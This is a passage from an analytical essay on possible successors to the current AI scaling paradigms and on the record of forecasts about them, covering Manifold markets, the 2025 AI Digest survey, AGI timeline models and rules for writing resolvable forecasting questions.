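In November 2026, NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* described a way for a world model to adjust during planning when, for example, an object weighs less than expected. LeCun was one of the researchers. The method combines world models with a limited kind of continual learning, but the work again does not provide a scaling curve.

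LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. By August, it had published theory papers but no model weights or demonstrations. That month, FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gave AMI a 15% chance of beating leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. The forecaster admits to believing in language models, which may have influenced the estimate. AMI also may not try to beat language models, since its chief executive calls world models complementary to them. In that case, world models might become a component of existing systems.

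### Learning without human text

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, want AI to learn mainly from its own experience. Their best example is AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It shows that a system can become better than any person without human data when the rules are known and each game has a clear result.

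But Patel's examples, unlike board games, are not perfectly grindable. A system that started without human knowledge would also have to discover much of what language models learn from text. Current reasoning models avoid this problem by learning first from text and then from their own attempts.

LeCun, Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik also doubt that trial and error is enough. In a March 2026 paper, described in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, they say that learning from action requires an enormous number of attempts. Learning from observation scales better, but it can't reliably separate causes from coincidences. They propose a third system that would decide when to use each kind of learning.

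### Companies looking for a new architecture

Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. Tworek once believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece of AGI, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that he changed his mind because better test results didn't fully carry over to real work.

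Core Automation wants to build the ability to learn into the architecture, so a model can keep updating during use without forgetting. Tworek also thinks learning from experience is broader than reinforcement learning. A person learning to kick a ball uses trial and error, but a person learning mathematics may read a definition and work out how it fits with what they know.

Anil sees another weakness in the transformer's limited number of layers, usually between a few dozen and about 100. Each layer performs one step of calculation, so the model can take only that many steps before it must produce a token. Chains of thought get around this limit by running the model through its layers again for each new token, but this is slow and uses a lot of compute. An architecture that could take more steps internally would be fairly easy to test against a reasoning model with the same compute. So far,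 the founders have described their plans but no results.

Sara Hooker, who previously led Cohere's research lab, founded Adaption Labs to build models that adapt to their users. In The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, she says that "scaling laws are broken" and disputes Amodei's claim that pretraining still brings gains. She argues that nobody will make their model four times larger next year, but that is a claim about how much labs will scale rather than whether the scaling laws hold.

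Hooker's company is working on ways to change a model's behaviour without the usual retraining, for example by changing how it chooses its next token. It also wants models to use less compute on easy questions. These methods could make AI cheaper and more useful, but Hooker gives no measurements showing whether they keep improving with much more compute.

### How the candidates score

Groups of agents do best on the four questions, mainly because companies already use them. They are weakest on the comparison at equal compute, where results range from large gains to large losses. Video has a scaling curve, but the curve tracks the wrong quantity. The table marks claims that come only from a developer as "company".

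| Candidate | What is scaled | Curve over several orders of magnitude | Better than existing methods at equal compute | Used in a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning during deployment | Experience from use | Not in the studies above | Not shown | Only as periodic retraining |
| Groups of agents | Agents and their messages | Partial, about 1.7 orders of magnitude in *WybeCoder* | On some tasks, worse on others | Yes (company) |
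| Video | Hours of video | Yes for video loss, unclear for general ability | Not shown | Partly, alongside text |
| Robot data | Hours of robot experience | Unclear | Unclear | In robots and cars |
| World models such as JEPA | Video, interaction and model size | Not in the results above | Faster planning in a small model, no win over language models | No |
| Learning without human text | Attempts in an environment | In games | In games | Only after pretraining on text |
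| Core Automation's architecture | Learning during use | No results reported | No results reported | No |
| Adaption Labs' methods | Unclear | No results reported | Claimed (company) | No |

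## How have forecasts of new paradigms fared?

Forecasters have predicted AI benchmark scores a year ahead fairly well, but there is very little evidence on how well they predict new paradigms. Most forecasts of new paradigms either name a direction without a date or give a date without a clear definition of what would count as a new paradigm.

### A market with no clear answer

Manifold is a site where users bet on future events with play money. Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* is a market on exactly this subject. In 2025 its traders gave these odds:

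| Release date | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 10% | 10% |
| Second half of 2025 | 23% | 33% |
| First half of 2026 | 24% | 57% |
| Second half of 2026 | 18% | 75% |
| First half of 2027 | 14% | 89% |
| Second half of 2027 | 7% | 96% |
| 2028 or later | 5% | about 100% |

If paradigms arrive at a constant rate, a 75% chance of at least one new paradigm in two years means about 0.7 paradigms a year, more than three times the rate on Jack Morris's list.

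Very few people can have thought hard about these odds, because total trading came to only 1,121 units of play money, and a new user gets 1,000 for joining. The Information reports that bets on a single OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that rich traders can easily manipulate thinly traded markets on distant events. Traders have less incentive to manipulate or correct the odds when they are betting play money.

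The question's wording is a bigger problem, and whoever wrote it called the question "fuzzy". The next paradigm has to be a significant advance and "different in some way". Smarter models and larger context windows wouldn't count, but a "near-infinite context window" or an "autonomous agent API" would. On Manifold, one commenter asked whether a big enough advance in learning from video and audio might count after all. Others suggested fewer hallucinations, models that update continuously, and models that reason in their internal numbers instead of words.

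The market was still open in 2025, and it is unclear whether Manifold has resolved it since. A judge who agrees with Jensen Huang that agents are a fourth scaling law could say the new paradigm has arrived, but one who wants a curve showing steady gains from more compute would probably disagree. The example of a near-infinite context window doesn't help much either, because nobody has said how large a window must be to count as near-infinite. Context windows had also stopped growing. According to Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Google's largest had shrunk to one million tokens, and GPT-5.2's was smaller than GPT-4.1's.

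Whether the traders look skilled would depend on who judges the outcome, because two judges could agree on everything AI companies released and still disagree on whether any of it was a new paradigm. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The traders' 75% would score 0.06 if the judge decided that a new paradigm had arrived by the end of 2026, and 0.56 if the judge decided that none had.

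Other markets on Manifold are much easier to judge. *Which months will Google OR OpenAI OR Anthropic release a new LLM* requires evidence from a company's official pages, and a model that is later withdrawn counts only if it was available for at least 24 hours. A market on reasoning in internal numbers names a specific mechanism, but a user still had to ask whether models that run the same layers repeatedly would count. The creator, who had promised not to trade, ruled that they would.

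### Did anyone foresee reasoning models?

Some people predicted the right direction before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Noam Brown had worked on AI systems for poker and the board game Diplomacy that search through possible moves before acting. When he joined OpenAI in July 2023, he announced that he wanted to make these methods general. He accepted that answers might cost 1,000 times more, but argued that people would pay that much for a new cancer drug.

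In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that a model could use far more compute on a problem if it learned to plan and correct its own errors. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach it these skills. OpenAI's o1 is close to what he described.

A reader could not have used either forecast to predict a product in September 2024, because Brown gave no date and Aschenbrenner included the advance among the gains he expected by 2027. Both forecasters also had an unusual advantage, since Brown was describing his own new job and Aschenbrenner had been at OpenAI while it was developing its reasoning method. Their success suggests that people close to a project can know where it is heading, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders can.

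Outsiders had some clues. The board-game study that Ord used for his exchange rate had shown in 2021 that a system could make up for less training by using more computation during play. Wei and colleagues published on chain-of-thought prompting the following year. But there were clues pointing to other methods too, and people tend to remember the forecasts that came true. If 20 researchers had each backed a different method and one had worked, one researcher would look prophetic although the group was right only 5% of the time. A fair record would include every method people named in 2022 and 2023, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

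The distinction between direction and date also applies to forecasts of continual learning. The Information reports that Ilya Sutskever expects AI that can learn new knowledge as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. This gives a direction and a rough date, but nobody can score it before about 2030, and scoring it will require a definition of "as well as a person." In 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 26% chance that a major language model would be capable of lifelong learning by the end of that year. Companies still relied on periodic retraining, so the correct answer was probably "no," but one result can't show whether 26% was a good estimate.

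### A conditional forecast from 2022

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth guessed that deep learning was about one transformer-sized advance away from human-level AI. The previous wave of enthusiasm had lasted 10 to 15 years before deep learning replaced it, but transformers arrived only about five years after the deep learning boom began, and another five years had passed since then. A simple extrapolation suggested that the next advance was due, and he was nervous that it might be imminent.

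He gave a 20% to 30% chance of human-level AI within about five years. He would expect it considerably later if another couple of years passed without an advance as big as the transformer, and without groups of language models suddenly becoming much more capable by talking to each other. He had already decided that diffusion models, which generate images, were not a big enough advance to count, because they didn't open up whole new classes of applications.

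By the end of 2024, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and o1. Judged by architecture, neither was as big an advance as the transformer, because both still used transformers. By that standard, Wentworth's condition was met and he should have expected human-level AI later. But progress on most measures sped up around the time of o1, so an advance smaller than the transformer was enough to change the trend. Willison reports that every notable AI laboratory released at least one reasoning model in 2025.

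Wentworth's forecast had an advantage over most others because he said in advance what evidence would change his mind. But his measure was open to interpretation. If the test was "opens up new classes of applications", someone could argue that reasoning models passed it by making long programming tasks practical, in which case his condition for changing his mind was never met. His 20% to 30% probability for human-level AI will be easier to score, though people will have to agree on what counts as human-level.

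Most other forecasts moved to earlier dates, although Wentworth's condition implied later ones. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. This doesn't prove Wentworth wrong, since those forecasters may have moved too far.

### Forecasts that progress would level off

A forecast that a trend will level off is partly a forecast about paradigms, because it assumes that no new paradigm will arrive in time to keep the trend going. As Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten, in early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data on time horizons and predicted that growth would soon slow. The next AI model released after their analysis had a longer time horizon than their curve predicted.

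It's easy to see how a careful team could make this mistake. In the simplest S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling has already been reached:

growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)

Here y is the current level, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate at the start. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months at first. At 10% of its ceiling, it doubles every 4.4 months. This difference is too small to detect with a few uncertain measurements, so the same data are compatible with a ceiling ten times the current level or a thousand times. The forecast ceiling therefore depends largely on which type of curve the forecaster chooses.

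Alexander gives two older examples. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would flatten out, and energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would slow. He chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. In his example of the airspeed record, the trend did eventually stop. Turbojets replaced propellers, ramjets later replaced turbojets, and each new type of engine raised the record. Then ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h and nobody paid to develop a replacement. A forecaster who kept predicting that a new type of engine would continue the trend would have been right several times before being badly wrong.

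One model above the Wharton curve shows that growth had not slowed when the team expected it to. It doesn't show whether the cause was a new paradigm or further gains from existing methods.

### A year of forecasts within one paradigm

The 2025 AI Digest survey is a better test of ordinary forecasting skill. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted AI benchmark scores and other outcomes for the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI and the survey's organisers published the results together.

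| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
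| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters' predictions were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for Cybench and OSWorld, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Overall, they were not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

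The same results allow a rough check on Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for January 2026. Their highest forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high, but their forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were well below the results. That fits their warning about o1, though three benchmarks are too few to show that reasoning caused the difference.

The survey respondents already knew about o1, and many had seen o3's results before they answered. Some predicted fast progress on programming because they thought reasoning models were well suited to it. The survey therefore shows that people can forecast the first full year of a paradigm once they know it exists, but it did not test whether they could predict the arrival of a new one.

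It also included four questions about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose. These three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time. Nobody could score the fourth forecast, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework during the year.

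### How timeline models treat new paradigms

The most detailed forecasts of when AI will reach human level mostly leave out new paradigms. The AI Futures Model of December 2025, for example, extends METR's trend in time horizons to estimate when AI will fully automate the coding work of an AI company. It then adjusts for growth in compute, the number of researchers and help from AI itself, but it includes no arrival rate for new paradigms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, has wondered whether it should include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the trend's slope.

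In the main version of his forecast, the time horizon's growth rate increases over time, and coding is fully automated in 2029. With steady exponential growth, this happens in 2034, or in 2030 if the faster growth of the reasoning era continues. Kokotajlo suspects that much of this faster growth came from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same pace. A judgement about how long the current paradigm will last can therefore move the forecast by about four years, even without considering the next paradigm.

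The model's builders adjust its forecasts by hand to account for missing factors. Eli Lifland moved his median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032 because the model might have unknown flaws and because data might run short. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident from 2062 to 2085. These adjustments are reasonable, but they combine the chance of a missing paradigm with every other way the model could be wrong. The team's previous model, published in April 2025, had predicted full automation of coding about three to five years earlier. Most of the change came from better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less of it came from new data on AI.

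Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that predicting "true" paradigm shifts and their effects is "near impossible", and they mostly discuss evolutions of the current paradigm instead. They define a shift as something like a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising a network. They count a topic as an evolution if a large community of researchers is already working on it with leading models, as with continual learning and nearly unlimited context.

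This definition makes their pessimism about forecasting partly true by construction. If many people can see a change coming, they will start working on it, and it will then count as an evolution. By the same definition, o1 was an evolution, and so was at least one advance that the Manifold market would count as a new paradigm. Their claim may well be right about architectures that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't show that a scaling paradigm the size of o1 is unpredictable.

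In a review, Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into camps by what they believe AGI requires. "Scaling maximalists" think current methods with small improvements are enough, and expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI requires more than that. Those who think targeted improvements would be enough expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, while those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. A third camp, the "economic skeptics", mainly doubts that AI will change the economy quickly, however capable it is. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed and checked it.

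The camps summarize people's beliefs well, but the need for a new paradigm supports a late date for AGI less strongly than it seems to. Even Alexander's full list, which has the lowest arrival rate of those we considered, gives about a 48% chance of a new paradigm by the end of 2035. Morris's list gives 85%. To expect AGI only after 2050, a forecaster has to believe that the required advance is much larger than most entries on these lists, that AGI requires several new paradigms, or that scaling up the new method will take many years. Each of these views is defensible but needs its own argument.

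Sarma and colleagues also point out that forecasters can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau by extending a trend. They recommend more forecasts of intermediate milestones, which would at least give forecasters a track record.

### Writing a question that can be scored

The Manifold market could have been much more informative if its author had settled a few rules in advance. The table gives one possible set for a question about learning during deployment.

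| What to settle | Example | Argument it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Axis of compute | Compute used to update a model's weights from its work for users | Whether agents or longer contexts count |
| Minimum range | At least a hundredfold increase, with results for three or more amounts of compute | Whether a single improvement is a paradigm |
| Required gain | At least ten percentage points for each tenfold increase, on a benchmark the author names now | Whether the improvement is large enough |
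| Comparison | A higher score than existing methods reach with the same total compute | Whether the method is only a new name for longer reasoning |
| Resolver | Three named people who don't bet on the question and use only public evidence | Who decides, and on what basis |
| Date | Publication by 31 December 2029 | Whether unpublished work inside a company counts |

One can test such rules on past cases. OpenAI's test-time chart for o1 would meet the requirements for range and gain, but requiring a thousandfold increase would exclude it. RLHF would fail because nobody has published a suitable curve. The gain from coordination in *WybeCoder* would fall short of the required range.

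The comparison rule is also a problem, because nobody outside OpenAI could have checked it for o1. With all six rules in force, the answer for o1 would have been "no", even though it is the clearest recent example of a new paradigm. Two separate questions would be better, one on whether the curve exists and another on whether the method performs better at equal compute.

The 2025 survey suggests some further rules. The starting level should be up to date. The revenue question relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the first scores for SWE-bench Verified predated o3. The author should say which version of a result is final. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. The author should also say what happens if a company stops publishing the measure, as OpenAI did with persuasion.

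A precise question can still miss the paradigm that arrives, because whoever writes it has to name the scaling axis in advance. One solution is to write a separate question for each candidate axis and another for "any other axis", with the same requirements for range and gain. Someone who had done this in 2022 could have counted o1 under "any other axis" even if they had not thought of its axis beforehand.

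Even with good questions, it will take a long time to learn which forecasters are skilled. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to each of a set of independent events that actually have a 20% chance. It takes about 24 events before the gap between the forecast and expected numbers of successes is twice as large as chance would usually produce. At two to six paradigms in several decades, nobody will collect 24 results on paradigms. Questions about smaller steps, such as whether a leading company will publish a scaling curve for continual learning by a given date, could reach that number within a few years. But a forecaster who predicts those steps well might still predict paradigms poorly.
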